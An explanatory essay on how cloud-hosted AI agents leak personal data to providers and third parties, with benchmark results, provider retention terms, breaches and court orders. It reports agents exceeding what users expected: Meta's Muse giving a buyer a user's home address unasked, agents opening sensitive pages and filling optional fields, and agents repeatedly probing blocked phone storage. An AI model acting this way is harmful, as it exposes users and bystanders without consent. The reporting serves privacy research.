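# Privacy leakage from cloud-hosted AI agents, and sanitizing personal data before it leaves the device

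## What does a cloud-hosted agent see when it handles personal data?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model, a program that generates text in response to text, chooses an action. Another program, called a tool, carries it out by opening a file, searching a mailbox or sending a message. The result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. People use agents to sort mail, book travel, check bills and sell things online. The most capable models need far more computing power than a phone or laptop, so most agents use a model that runs in the data center of a hosting company, called the provider. Everything the model works from must be sent there, and for a personal errand that includes messages, files and account records as well as the user's instructions.

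Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) note in *Agents That Know Too Much* that the main privacy worry about a chatbot was whether it would repeat something memorized from its training data, which a developer could deal with in one place by filtering the answer. An agent has no single place to filter, because sensitive details pass through the searches it issues, the records it retrieves, the arguments it sends to tools, the notes it stores for later sessions and the messages it exchanges with other agents. Much of this happens before the user sees any answer.

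### The loop and the transcript

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, runs on the user's computer and by default consults a model on OpenAI's servers. The software on the computer combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a text, which it sends to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for a program to do something, such as list the files in a folder. For a tool call, the software runs it, adds the output to the text it sent before, and sends the whole text again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

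The transcript is everything sent to the model at a given step: instructions, the user's request, earlier steps and tool outputs. Some of it is there before the user writes anything. Codex inserts the path of the current folder ahead of the first message, and in Bolin's example, the path contains the author's account name.

Tool outputs have to go into the transcript because the model has no other access to them. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything itself. It outputs a tool name and arguments, the user's application runs the operation, and the next request contains the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's result. In this arrangement the model keeps nothing between requests, so it can use only what the application sends.

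Each request repeats the earlier tool outputs, so the total text sent grows quadratically with the number of tool calls, as Bolin acknowledges. If each of *n* calls produces an output of the same length, the request after the first call carries one output, the request after the second carries two, and the total over the task is 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 outputs. Twenty calls therefore send 210 outputs' worth of text. OpenAI offers an option to refer back to an earlier response instead of resending it, but OpenAI then has to store the history. Codex does not use this option, partly to accommodate customers who have arranged for OpenAI to retain none of their data. When a transcript grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a condensed version that OpenAI's servers produce.

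A bank balance that enters the transcript at step two stays there for later steps and questions, even when it is irrelevant to them. If a filter misses the balance when the agent reads it, every later request can include it, though the provider learns no more from 20 copies than from one.

### Where the tools run

An agent that runs locally can still send personal data to the cloud. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on the user's machine, but according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, it sends all user prompts and model outputs over the network. Encryption protects this traffic in transit but ends at the provider, where the model needs readable text. So when a tool opens a file on a laptop, the file's contents can reach a data center a moment later, even if no other program is involved, because the model that requested them runs there.

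Other products have moved more of their processing off the device. Since October 6, 2026, new tasks that individual subscribers start in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, run in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers and access the user's computer through a desktop app. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, the servers process any local file that the agent opens through the app, and users should avoid granting access to sensitive files such as financial documents. This advice is sound, but it rules out many tasks that someone might want an agent to do.

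Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, runs entirely in the cloud. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a dedicated virtual machine, a walled-off computer inside the company's data centers, that holds the agent, its browser, the user's data and the credentials for connected services. OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, also run on their own cloud computers, as Grantham-Philips (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*. This setup can limit on-device sanitization, which removes, replaces or coarsens the sensitive parts of data before anything goes to the cloud. When a cloud agent fetches mail directly from a mail service, the mail may never pass through the user's phone, in which case software on the phone can't sanitize it.

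### A constructed example: can the rent be paid?

The following case is invented, but its two amounts come from an example in *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026). *PAAC* puts both amounts in the user's question. This case puts them in documents, where an agent would more often find them.

Alice asks an agent on her laptop whether she can pay this month's rent, without giving any figures. The software sends her question to the cloud model with the instructions and the list of tools, and the model returns a tool call to open her latest bank statement. A program on the laptop extracts the statement's text, and the second request contains the question and the full statement. The model then returns a call to search her messages for the landlord. The third request contains the question, the statement and the one message the laptop found. The model answers that she can pay and will have $234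 left.

| What the provider received | What the answer required |
|---|---|
| Alice's name, home address and full account number | Nothing |
| Closing balance of $1,234 | The amount |
| A month of transactions, with her employer's name, a pharmacy, a psychotherapist and two transfers to her sister | Nothing |
| The landlord's name, phone number and bank details | Nothing |
| Rent of $1,000, due on the first | The amount |
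| The landlord's remark that the upstairs neighbor is in the hospital | Nothing |

Answering the question required only two numbers and one subtraction, 1,234 − 1,000 = 234. By the time Alice had her answer, the statement had gone to the provider twice, and it will go a third time if she then asks whether she can also afford a train ticket.

Data-protection law calls this principle data minimization, which means collecting, keeping and disclosing no more than a stated purpose requires. The right-hand column is slightly oversimplified. If an electricity payment leaves Alice's account on the 30th, an agent that looked only at the closing balance would give her a wrong answer, so it would have good reason to check the list of transactions too. How much a task requires is partly a matter of judgment, and a person or program must make that judgment before the data leaves the device. Even interpreted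 broadly, this task did not require the psychotherapist's name or the neighbor's illness.

The neighbor and the landlord never agreed to this. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech similarly told Grantham-Philips that an agent that reads a person's inbox also reads what friends and family sent. In the same report, Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto said that an agent with access to a credit card reads the whole transaction history within a second. The owner can withdraw access afterward, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has already seen.

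A tool with narrower access would help somewhat. In May 2026, OpenAI began letting some paying subscribers in the United States connect their accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions to ChatGPT (Quartz, 2026). According to American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users*, ChatGPT can then see balances, transactions, investments and liabilities, but not full account numbers. If Alice had used such a connection, ChatGPT would not have received her full account number, but it would still have received her transactions, which are the more intimate part of her statement.

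### The trust boundary and two kinds of leak

A trust boundary is the line between the parts of a system that may see raw data and the parts that may not. For a design that sanitizes data before it leaves, the line is the edge of the device: Alice's laptop may hold her statement, and the provider's servers may not. (In its advice on Cowork, Anthropic uses the phrase differently, for the set of sources that a user considers safe. The concern there is malicious text coming in, and here it is personal data going out.)

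Treating the device as the privacy boundary implies some doubt about the provider, which researchers usually state as a formal assumption. Yuan and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious provider, one that runs the service correctly but may try to learn what it can from the data it receives. The assumption doesn't describe how any actual company behaves. It leaves out a provider that cheats, which is a larger omission for agents than for, say, a file-storage service, because the model picks the tool calls. A dishonest provider could have the model request Alice's tax folder in the middle of the rent question, and the software on the laptop would fetch it unless a rule there forbade it.

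Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, place the boundary to be guarded between the agent and its tools. They trust the step from user to agent, since the user chose to use the agent. They call the step from agent to tool semi-trusted, because the tool's operator has its own data policies and a single request may trigger 5 to 20 tool calls. Trust varies when one agent hands work to another, as the user agreed only to the first agent's practices. They treat the tool's operator as honest but curious and put malicious model providers out of scope. They weight exposure by destination: 0.2 for a tool on the device, 0.5 for a remote tool run by the same provider, 0.8 for a third party under contract and 1.0 for a third party without one. Li and Xu therefore trust the step that Yuan and colleagues set out to protect, so a defense built for one of these steps could leave the other exposed.

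The two maps correspond to two kinds of leak. Alice's data leaked to the provider that hosts the model. An agent can also leak data to outside recipients it contacts during a task, such as a weather service, a shop or a stranger. In an example from Li and Xu, a user asks about the weather near an oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center in New York. The agent sends the weather service the center's full name and street address, though the city's name would be enough. Li and Xu gave 20 everyday requests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B, and found at least one unneeded sensitive item in 81 to 88 percent of the resulting tool calls. Explicit instructions to minimize such data lowered the rate to between 36 and 76 percent, depending on the model. When asked to email a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned the user's panic attacks. These models date from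 2024, and the rates may not hold for current ones.

In the fall of 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace, Grantham-Philips reported that October. Within a day, Muse had struck a deal and given the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer turned up late at night, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, all without his knowledge. Meta had announced that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions like sending an email or making a purchase. Robb later learned that Muse had disclosed his address because he had granted it an "always allow" permission when he first let it into his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had expected it to ask him anyway.

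Hiding the address from the model's provider would have done little to protect Robb. Meta already had the address because it runs the marketplace that held it, as well as the agent and the model behind it. Even if another company had hosted the model, and Robb's device had replaced the address in the transcript with a placeholder, the model could still have written a message offering pickup at the placeholder. For the message to be useful, the device would have had to restore the real address before sending it, and the buyer would have seen the address.

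A buyer needs an address to collect a keyboard, but this disclosure came at the wrong time and without Robb's consent. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Lahjouji and Colaco summarize, fits the case better than secrecy does because it judges a disclosure by its context, the roles of sender and recipient, and the norms that govern the exchange. Under this theory, the address is acceptable in a message that Robb approves but not in one he doesn't know about. A device that restores real values before a message goes out is a natural place to ask for the user's permission, but that check would protect Robb equally well if the provider could see everything.

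There are three broad responses to the leak to the provider. The first is to trust the provider because of its contract terms or because of hardware designed to keep out even its own staff. Meta promises a version of Muse that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds. The second is to keep everything on the device and run a smaller model there. The smaller model is less capable, and according to Yuan and colleagues, the gap widens in agent tasks because the transcript grows with every step. The third is to sanitize the data and split the work, so that the cloud model plans with stand-ins for Alice's balance and rent while her laptop, which has the real figures, does the subtraction.

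## How does private data reach the cloud model without being typed?

Alice's bank statement reached the provider as the output of a tool, without her typing any of it. Private data also reaches the provider through screenshots, details an agent saved from earlier tasks, and commands that read a phone's storage.

### Tool outputs

Tools often return more than the task needs. A file usually has no access rules for its individual parts, as Lahjouji and Colaco note, so an agent that can open a file can read all of it. Many commands also print unrequested information.

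*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) gives the example of an agent debugging a problem on a user's computer. The agent runs `ps`, which lists running programs, and the output includes the full text of the command that started an experiment. That command uses a stored access key for a cloud service if one exists, and otherwise uses a key written in the command itself. The output therefore contains the written key, which goes to the provider with the next request and stays in the transcript for later turns.

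Many scanners for leaked credentials look for a name, an equals sign and a value, or for the format of one company's keys. They can easily miss a key like this one, which sits inside a longer expression in the middle of a list of programs.

File names can be just as revealing. Another of Xia and Park's examples is the path `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf`, which reveals the user's name, probably her employer's, and that Bob may be about to lose his job. Xia and Park call details that identify a person, an organization or a computer structural bindings, and distinguish them from secret values such as passwords and keys, which unlock things. A scanner for secret values will miss this path, and a filter for file paths can miss a key inside a web address. Someone who notices a leaked key can cancel and replace it, but can't undo the disclosure about Bob.

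Paths turn up constantly when an agent works with files. Xia and Park built 30 artificial sessions to test for this kind of leak, and the sessions contain 9,229 paths, about 300 each. They imitate programming work, so an agent that sorts mail would probably encounter fewer.

### Command-line access to a phone

Most phone agents look at the screen and tap on it. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead connected programming agents such as Claude Code to Android through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a developer tool for sending text commands to a phone. The agents saw only the text those commands returned.

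Working from the command line, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.7 completed 71.8 percent of AndroidWorld, a standard set of 116 kinds of phone task. The best screen-based agent that Gu and colleagues ran themselves completed 69.3 percent. They also wrote 45 tasks to suit the command line, such as finding out whether anyone had texted the user during yesterday's meetings. Command-line agents completed 61 to 69 percent of these, and screen-based agents completed 22 to 33 percent. Developers therefore have a good reason to build agents that use the command line.

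Android asks the user for permission before an ordinary app can read contacts or messages. ADB is a developer channel that the phone's owner turns on in the settings, and its commands run under a system account, not as an app. Gu and colleagues warn that on a real phone, an agent with this access reads private storage directly, without the prompts and other checks that apps face. It can also read records that never appear on a screen, such as notification logs. Since the model runs in the cloud, whatever the agent reads goes to the provider at every step.

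Gu and colleagues warn of this risk but did not count how many private items their agents sent. Android still blocks some of this access. In 6.3 percent of the command-line failures they classified, the agent repeatedly tried to reach the clipboard or text messages and was stopped by Android 13's permission checks. They also ran their tests on simulated phones, which restrict access less than the phones people buy. On an ordinary phone, ADB generally can't open another app's private database unless the owner has unlocked administrator access.

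A command can also disclose less than a screenshot of an inbox if, for example, it returns only the texts received between two and three o'clock. But the model writes the command, and without information about how an app stores its data, it has to explore first. Gu and colleagues instructed their agents to find the relevant data and inspect what was there before changing anything. This is a sensible way to complete the task, but it can send a lot of unrelated data to the provider.

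### Screenshots

An agent that works from screenshots receives one at each step, showing everything on the display. Suppose Alice's phone agent opened her messages to find the landlord. The screenshot would also show her other recent conversations, with the start of the latest message in each. It might capture a notification from her pharmacy too. Even her home screen would reveal something about her if it had icons for a glucose tracker and a dating app. Some agents also use a text description of the buttons and labels on the screen, but most rely on screenshots because these work in almost any app.

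In *PriMobiBench*, Cen, Cong and colleagues (2026) measured how much personal information a model can extract from such screenshots. They gave each of 50 invented users a profile with 25 kinds of information in five categories: identifiers, social attributes, behaviors and preferences, health, and finances. They recorded an agent carrying out set tasks in 16 Android apps and planted details from the profiles in the screenshots. They entered about two-thirds of the details in the phone or app before taking the screenshot, and added the rest to the image with an image generator. Some details appeared outside any app, in status bars, notifications and widgets, and others in places like chats and order records. The 320 recordings contain 2,960 planted details, or about nine in a recording of 11 screenshots.

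Cen and colleagues then showed the screenshots to five models that can read images. They asked each model to identify personal information in each screenshot, then to build a profile of the user from the whole recording. The profile scores below come from prompts that asked the model to reason step by step. The weakest and strongest models scored as follows:

| Share the model got right | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-5-mini |
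|---|---|---|
| Planted details in single screenshots | 43.8% | 82.5% |
| Profile attributes, all | 40.1% | 69.5% |
| Profile attributes shown explicitly | 58.9% | 83.3% |
| Profile attributes inferred from clues | 25.9% | 59.1% |

One passage of the paper reports that GPT-5-mini scored 74.7 percent on single screenshots, but 82.5 percent is more consistent with its separate scores for details entered in the phone (82.9 percent) and details painted in (81.7 percent). When building profiles, GPT-5-mini was best at identifying names, genders, phone numbers and email addresses, scoring 87 to 93 percent. Most models got fewer than half of the behaviors and preferences right, since inferring these requires combining several weak clues from different screens.

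These figures show what a provider could extract, not that any provider does so. They also don't measure how much private information a typical screen contains, because the researchers decided how much to plant. Planting the details doesn't seem to have made the test easier. On unaltered screenshots, GPT-5-mini recognized 81.2 percent of the naturally occurring details and got 72.4 percent of the profile attributes right. On iPhone screenshots, the figures were 78.6 and 65.2 percent. GPT-5-mini is a small model by the standards of late 2026, so the best current models can probably extract more.

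It is less clear how much of this exposure was unnecessary. Cen and colleagues classed 24.8 percent of the private information as irrelevant to the task and 19.7 percent as relevant. The other 55.5 percent was in neither group, so the unnecessary share could be well above a quarter.

Users can't be relied on to spot the problem. Cen and colleagues showed recordings to 16 people and asked which kinds of information seemed at risk. In 32 percent of the cases where a participant saw little risk or was unsure, the models had inferred the attribute correctly. Interests and occupation were typical examples, because no single screen states them.

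### Memory and saved profiles

Many agents keep notes between tasks so that the user doesn't have to repeat an address or preference. *PRIVSCOPE* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how these notes end up in requests to the cloud. In the agents it considers, a small model on the device handles routine steps and hands harder ones to a cloud model. The device also holds what the paper calls the working state, which consists of a user profile and a history of earlier tasks. The profile includes details such as the user's name, address, insurance and payment information, while the history includes tool outputs, past decisions and preferences that the agent has inferred.

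When the local model hands over a step, it assembles a request:

*P* = Pack(*r*, *τ*, *W*)

Here *r* is the user's request, *τ* is the step the cloud model should carry out, *W* is the working state, and *P* is the text that leaves the device. Pack is whatever procedure the local model uses to choose what goes into *P*. Its purpose is to get the task done, so it tends to include anything that looks useful, since leaving out a needed detail can make the task fail and including an unnecessary one usually causes no visible problem.

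Seeam and colleagues call the result over-disclosure and describe three forms of it:

- Residue from earlier tasks. The user once gave the agent some free times for a client meeting, and the agent includes them in a request about a dinner reservation.
- Irrelevant details. A search for nearby dentists includes the user's date of birth and insurance number, which play no part in finding a dentist.
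- Needless precision. The cloud model does need a location, but it gets the exact address when the neighborhood would do. The same goes for an exact date in place of a week, or a precise symptom in place of a type of care.

They also formally define text in a request as over-disclosure if the step doesn't need it in any form, or needs it only in a less specific form. Residue and irrelevant details both meet the first condition, and software can delete them. Needless precision is harder to fix because the software has to rewrite the detail and decide how vague it can be. For example, replacing a home address with "somewhere in Ohio" protects it well but is too vague for finding a nearby dentist.

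Many of these details are useful later in the task. For example, the agent needs the insurance number to book an appointment after the cloud model returns a list of dentists, but the device can supply it then. In 100 simulated medical-booking tasks with no protection, Seeam and colleagues measured profile leakage at 17.7 percent.

An agent can also carry private details forward within a single task. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) tested shopping agents on Amazon and eBay and examined the agents' running notes. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the notes included details such as marital status and health conditions for 5 to 10 steps in a row, while with OpenAI's o3 they included only the immediate goal. The choice of model therefore affects how long a detail stays in use, even when the task is the same.

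### How often do agents use data that a task does not need?

Most tests of data minimization in agents measure what the agent passes on to a website or an app, rather than what reaches the provider. Their results still show that agents poorly separate the data a task needs from the other data available to them.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025), an early test from researchers at Meta, has 246 tasks set in copies of a discussion forum, a shop and a site for software projects. Each task came with a chat, an email thread or notes that contained both useful information and an irrelevant sensitive fact. In one, a user wants to comment on a colleague's code, and the chat also mentions another colleague's upcoming absence. Agents using GPT and Llama models included the sensitive fact in what they wrote in 12 to 46 percent of tasks, and an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet did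 so in about 10 percent. Most leaks occurred when the agent had to write something long. At least one model leaked the fact in 89 of the 96 tasks that called for a forum post.

These models are now old, but the test's design is still instructive. The agent's input included the entire chat, so when Zharmagambetov and colleagues used models through OpenAI and Anthropic, the provider received the sensitive fact in every task, even when the agent behaved perfectly. A good score on such a test therefore doesn't show what the provider has seen.

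Newer models still have the problem. In *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 300 tasks in 10 imitation phone apps. The apps recorded everything the agent typed, even in forms it never submitted. The researchers checked whether the agent asked for personal data it didn't need, re-entered a phone number or email address in an unnecessary sign-up box, or filled in optional personal fields. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks, 82.8 percent, but only 47.2 percent of tasks were both completed and above the researchers' privacy threshold, so about 43 percent of the tasks it completed fell short on privacy. Qwen 3.5 Plus had the highest share of tasks that met both criteria, 47.6 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest, 22 percent.

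All five models did worst on optional fields, even though leaving them blank takes no special insight. Tang and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward completing things. They acknowledge that the threshold is a judgment call, and a stricter or looser one changes the ranking.

*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) has the newest figures on agents' use of data that the user never gave them for the task. The agents filled in web forms for a job application, a product return, a trip and a medical visit. In the main test, the agent had a summary of what the user was willing to share, but the form required one item that the summary lacked. The agent could also open more sensitive sources, such as the user's order history. A person might leave the field blank or give up on the form, but the agents often searched for the missing item, and each page they opened became part of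 the transcript.

The pages an agent opens matter more for leakage to the provider than what it finally submits. In the medical task, GPT-5.4 opened 16.7 percent of the sensitive sources when the summary was complete and 58.3 percent when an item was missing. In the product return task, the share opened by GPT-5.4 Mini rose from 22 to 46 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the full GPT-5.4 opened at least 74 percent of the sensitive pages whether or not anything was missing. In the job application task, three models made up a plausible email address instead of searching for the real one, so they failed the task but disclosed nothing.

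Cheong and colleagues found that unauthorized disclosure to the websites averaged about 37 percent across the agents and models they tested. The rate was high partly because they worded the forms to encourage extra information, for instance by suggesting that more detail would reduce follow-up questions. When agents had the ordinary task documents and a plainly worded return form, over-disclosure was between 0 and 2.6 percent. In the medical task, it was 31 to 77 percent even with plain wording. Telling the agents which sources they could use worked poorly, because they completed only 30 percent of the tasks and still disclosed unauthorized information in 77 percent of those.

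### What a filter on the user's prompt misses

The user's prompt is an obvious place to put a filter, since it is a single piece of text that the software has before anything else happens. Filtering it can help when people paste in more than they need to. In Roh and colleagues' shopping tests, the prompt contained irrelevant details as part of a chat or an email. Removing them improved both privacy and task success, which rose by as much as 17.9 percentage points.

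A filter for personal data has to work well and run on the user's device. Zharmagambetov and colleagues had GPT-4o remove unneeded data before their agents started, and were not satisfied with the results. Even a perfect GPT-4o filter would protect the user only from the websites, because GPT-4o runs in the cloud and its provider receives the unfiltered text.

A prompt filter would find little private data to remove on the routes in this section. Alice's question would pass through any filter unchanged, and her bank statement and the landlord's message would enter the transcript only after the filter ran. A screenshot arrives even later, as an image that a text filter can't read. The local model adds details from a saved profile when it assembles the request, and the user may never see them there.

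Software also can't tell from the prompt alone what the agent will read. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists three obstacles to data minimization in agents: working out what data a request in everyday language requires, keeping unneeded data out of the model's context while it works, and limiting what tools can reach when nobody knows at the outset exactly what they will need. A prompt filter helps with the first, but only for the words the user typed. That isn't enough in Cheong and colleagues' product return, where the user gave the agent an item, a date and a reason, and the agent opened the account pages on its own.

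Xia and Park conclude that the check has to cover tool outputs and anything else the agent's software takes in. In practice, the check has to run where the software assembles the transcript and examine each new piece, including images, before the request leaves the device.

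## What can happen to the data once the provider has it?

Alice's agent sent her bank statement to the provider twice while working out whether she could pay the rent. Alice now relies on the company to delete the statement on schedule, keep it out of training data unless she agrees, stop employees from reading it without good reason, and protect it from intruders and bugs in the company's software. She also relies on the company to resist demands from courts and governments as far as the law allows. Providers put most of these commitments in writing, usually with exceptions.

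### How long do providers keep it?

How long a provider keeps data affects nearly every other risk, because nobody can steal, read or demand data that the provider has already deleted. OpenAI and Anthropic keep ChatGPT and Claude chats in a user's account until the user deletes them, then normally remove them from their systems within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, last updated in June 2026.

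Companies that build their own agents usually connect them to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to the model. Business terms apply to these requests. OpenAI keeps logs of them for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Anthropic deletes them within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Google keeps Gemini API requests for 55 days to detect policy violations, according to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, which includes an October 2026 audit of 30 AI products.

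| Terms in late 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 18 months by default |
| Temporary or incognito chats | Up to 30 days | 30 days | 72 hours |
| Training on personal chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | If the user allows it | Yes, while the Keep Activity setting is on |
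| API requests | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | 55 days |

Providers can keep some chats much longer than their standard retention periods. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its rules, the company may keep the text for two years and the safety scores for seven. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. OpenAI sets no time limit for chats it must keep for security or legal reasons.

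The terms that apply to the data can depend more on the type of account than on the program. Someone who signs in to Claude Code with a personal subscription gets Anthropic's consumer terms, while a colleague who runs it with a company's API key gets the business terms.

### Who can use it or read it?

OpenAI may train its models on personal chats unless the user opts out. Anthropic gave existing users until October 8, 2025 to choose whether to allow training on their chats, and it may keep the chats of those who agree for up to five years in de-identified form. A user who later changes their mind can stop future use, but Anthropic doesn't remove the data from models it has already trained. Neither company trains on business customers' data by default. OpenAI made that commitment for its workplace products and API in terms dated January 2026.

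Software checks many requests for misuse, and people read some of them. OpenAI lets a limited number of employees and contractors see consumer content to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. Google sends a subset of chats to reviewers and disconnects those chats from the user's account before outside contractors see them. Removing the account link helps less with an agent's transcript than with a typical chat, because the transcript can include documents that identify the user, such as Alice's statement, which has her name and address at the top.

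Turning off Google's Keep Activity setting stops people from reviewing chats to improve products, but they may still read them for safety reasons. In the October 2026 audit, only 6 of 30 products let users opt out of human review, and the companies documented the default state of only 40 percent of their privacy settings and actions. The audit examined the companies' documentation and did not test whether the controls work.

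### How the terms change for agents and connected apps

Google's 72-hour option works well for a private question, but it isn't available for many agent tasks. Gemini can't connect to Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Google Drive, when Keep Activity is off. Gemini Spark, Google's agent with its own remote browser and computer, also needs Keep Activity on. Anyone who wants Gemini to search their Gmail therefore has to accept longer storage, and possibly training and human review. Some connections, including phone calls and messages, still work with the setting off.

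Gemini can also operate Android apps by taking screenshots. Trained reviewers look at these screenshots when Keep Activity is on. Google advises against using the feature for tasks that involve sensitive information.

When a user deleted a conversation with OpenAI's first general-purpose agent, the company took up to 90 days to remove it and its screenshots, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, compared with 30 days for other chats. OpenAI has since withdrawn the agent. Its replacement for browser tasks handles information from websites under the user's ordinary data settings, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. The model can't see passwords that users enter in a secure form, but the browser stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires.

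Disconnecting an app doesn't remove what an agent has already read from it. If Alice connected her bank to ChatGPT and then changed her mind, she would also have to delete the chats that used the data, as OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* explains. She would have to delete saved files and memories separately, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. Similarly, Grantham-Philips reported that users can stop OpenAI's dots and ChatGPT from sharing memories, but that this doesn't automatically delete what the agent has already received.

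The agent may also send a connected app relevant parts of the conversation, saved memories and the user's approximate location. The app's own terms then apply to that data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns in *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools* that add-ons are easy to lose track of and likely to have different privacy practices from the main product.

Employers may also keep copies. Anthropic offers organizations a Compliance API for auditing employees' use of its products. The transcripts it provides of Cowork and Claude Code sessions on employees' own machines are stored for six years by default, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

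### Zero data retention

The strongest contractual option is zero data retention, under which the provider keeps neither the prompt nor the answer after processing a request. OpenAI and Anthropic offer it to business customers they approve. People with personal accounts can't get it, even if they pay. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) lists ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans among those excluded.

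Zero retention also generally excludes agents that run on the provider's servers. OpenAI stores the state of agents built with its agents service until the customer deletes it, and Anthropic does the same with transcripts from its Managed Agents, because both services need stored data to resume a task. Anthropic's arrangement also excludes file storage, code that runs on its servers, and its connector for outside tools. It does cover tools for controlling a computer or browser, because these run on the customer's side and Anthropic does not store the screenshots. A company therefore usually has to run the agent loop on its own machines, rather than rent the whole agent, to get zero retention for most of what the agent reads.

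On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring of its most capable models, even for customers with zero-retention contracts. Its reason, given in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt to find one that works, which is hard to detect if the provider doesn't keep the requests. Anthropic says that its staff can't read the retained text by default, that only a small group can review flagged cases, and that a tamper-proof log records each access.

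OpenAI took a different approach in August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across related requests while the text stays in the customer's storage, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff receive only a limited signal about the type of risk. Anthropic soon announced a similar system. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to objections from business customers. That title somewhat overstates the change, because according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, thirty-day retention remains the default for these models, though eligible customers can use zero retention temporarily while the new system rolls out.

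Zero retention has exceptions as well. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material for human review, and it can withdraw a model from zero retention for a particular customer with written notice. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may store content where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. These exceptions are narrow and mostly reasonable, but customers can't check how often the companies use them.

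### Software faults and breaches

On March 20, 2023, a fault in an open-source library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI took the service offline and later said that some users might also have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation. During a nine-hour window that day, the fault may have exposed payment details of 1.2 percent of active ChatGPT Plus subscribers, including names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiration dates of their cards.

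In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an intruder had copied data from Mixpanel, a company that analyzed traffic on the website OpenAI runs for its API customers. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no prompts or answers.

A much larger exposure came from Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' questions to models from several companies. 404 Media reported in early 2026 that the app's developer had misconfigured a database, which let an outside researcher reach about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The app kept its own copies of the messages, so OpenAI's or Google's retention terms could not have protected them.

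Faults can also defeat a customer's own controls. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot summarized emails with confidentiality labels in users' Sent and Drafts folders, even where employers had set rules to keep such emails away from it. BleepingComputer reported that Microsoft had known of the fault since January 21 and began rolling out a fix in February. Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see, but Copilot had still processed the emails.

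Users and companies sometimes disagree about whether a fault occurred. In the fall of 2026, Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., reported that Meta's agent Muse had monitored notifications on a Mac, including messages, without permission. According to Grantham-Philips, Meta replied that this access is "entirely opt-in" and requires the user to turn on two settings. Aten denied granting either permission.

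The two OpenAI incidents were limited in scope, and the 2023 fault lasted hours. But a similar fault could now do more damage, because an agent's transcript can contain far more than a chat title. A stranger who saw the first message of one of Alice's chats would find a question about rent, and one who saw the next few steps would find her bank statement.

### Court orders and government demands

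Retention terms nearly always make an exception for legal obligations. In 2025, a copyright lawsuit triggered that exception for most ChatGPT users. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for training models on its articles, and it wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing them. On May 13, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output data that it would otherwise have deleted.

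OpenAI told its users that the order forced it to keep consumer ChatGPT and API content, including deleted chats and temporary chats that would normally have disappeared within 30 days. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or API customers with zero-retention contracts. OpenAI challenged the order, but a district judge upheld it in June 2025. The duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, after about four and a half months, though OpenAI had to keep some of the data it had already set aside.

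In November 2025, the magistrate judge then ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts a sample of 20 million chats after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that almost all of the chats had nothing to do with the case, but a district judge upheld this order too in January 2026. The lawyers had to keep the chats confidential. Still, the people who wrote them had no part in the lawsuit and could not have predicted this disclosure from the 30-day deletion period.

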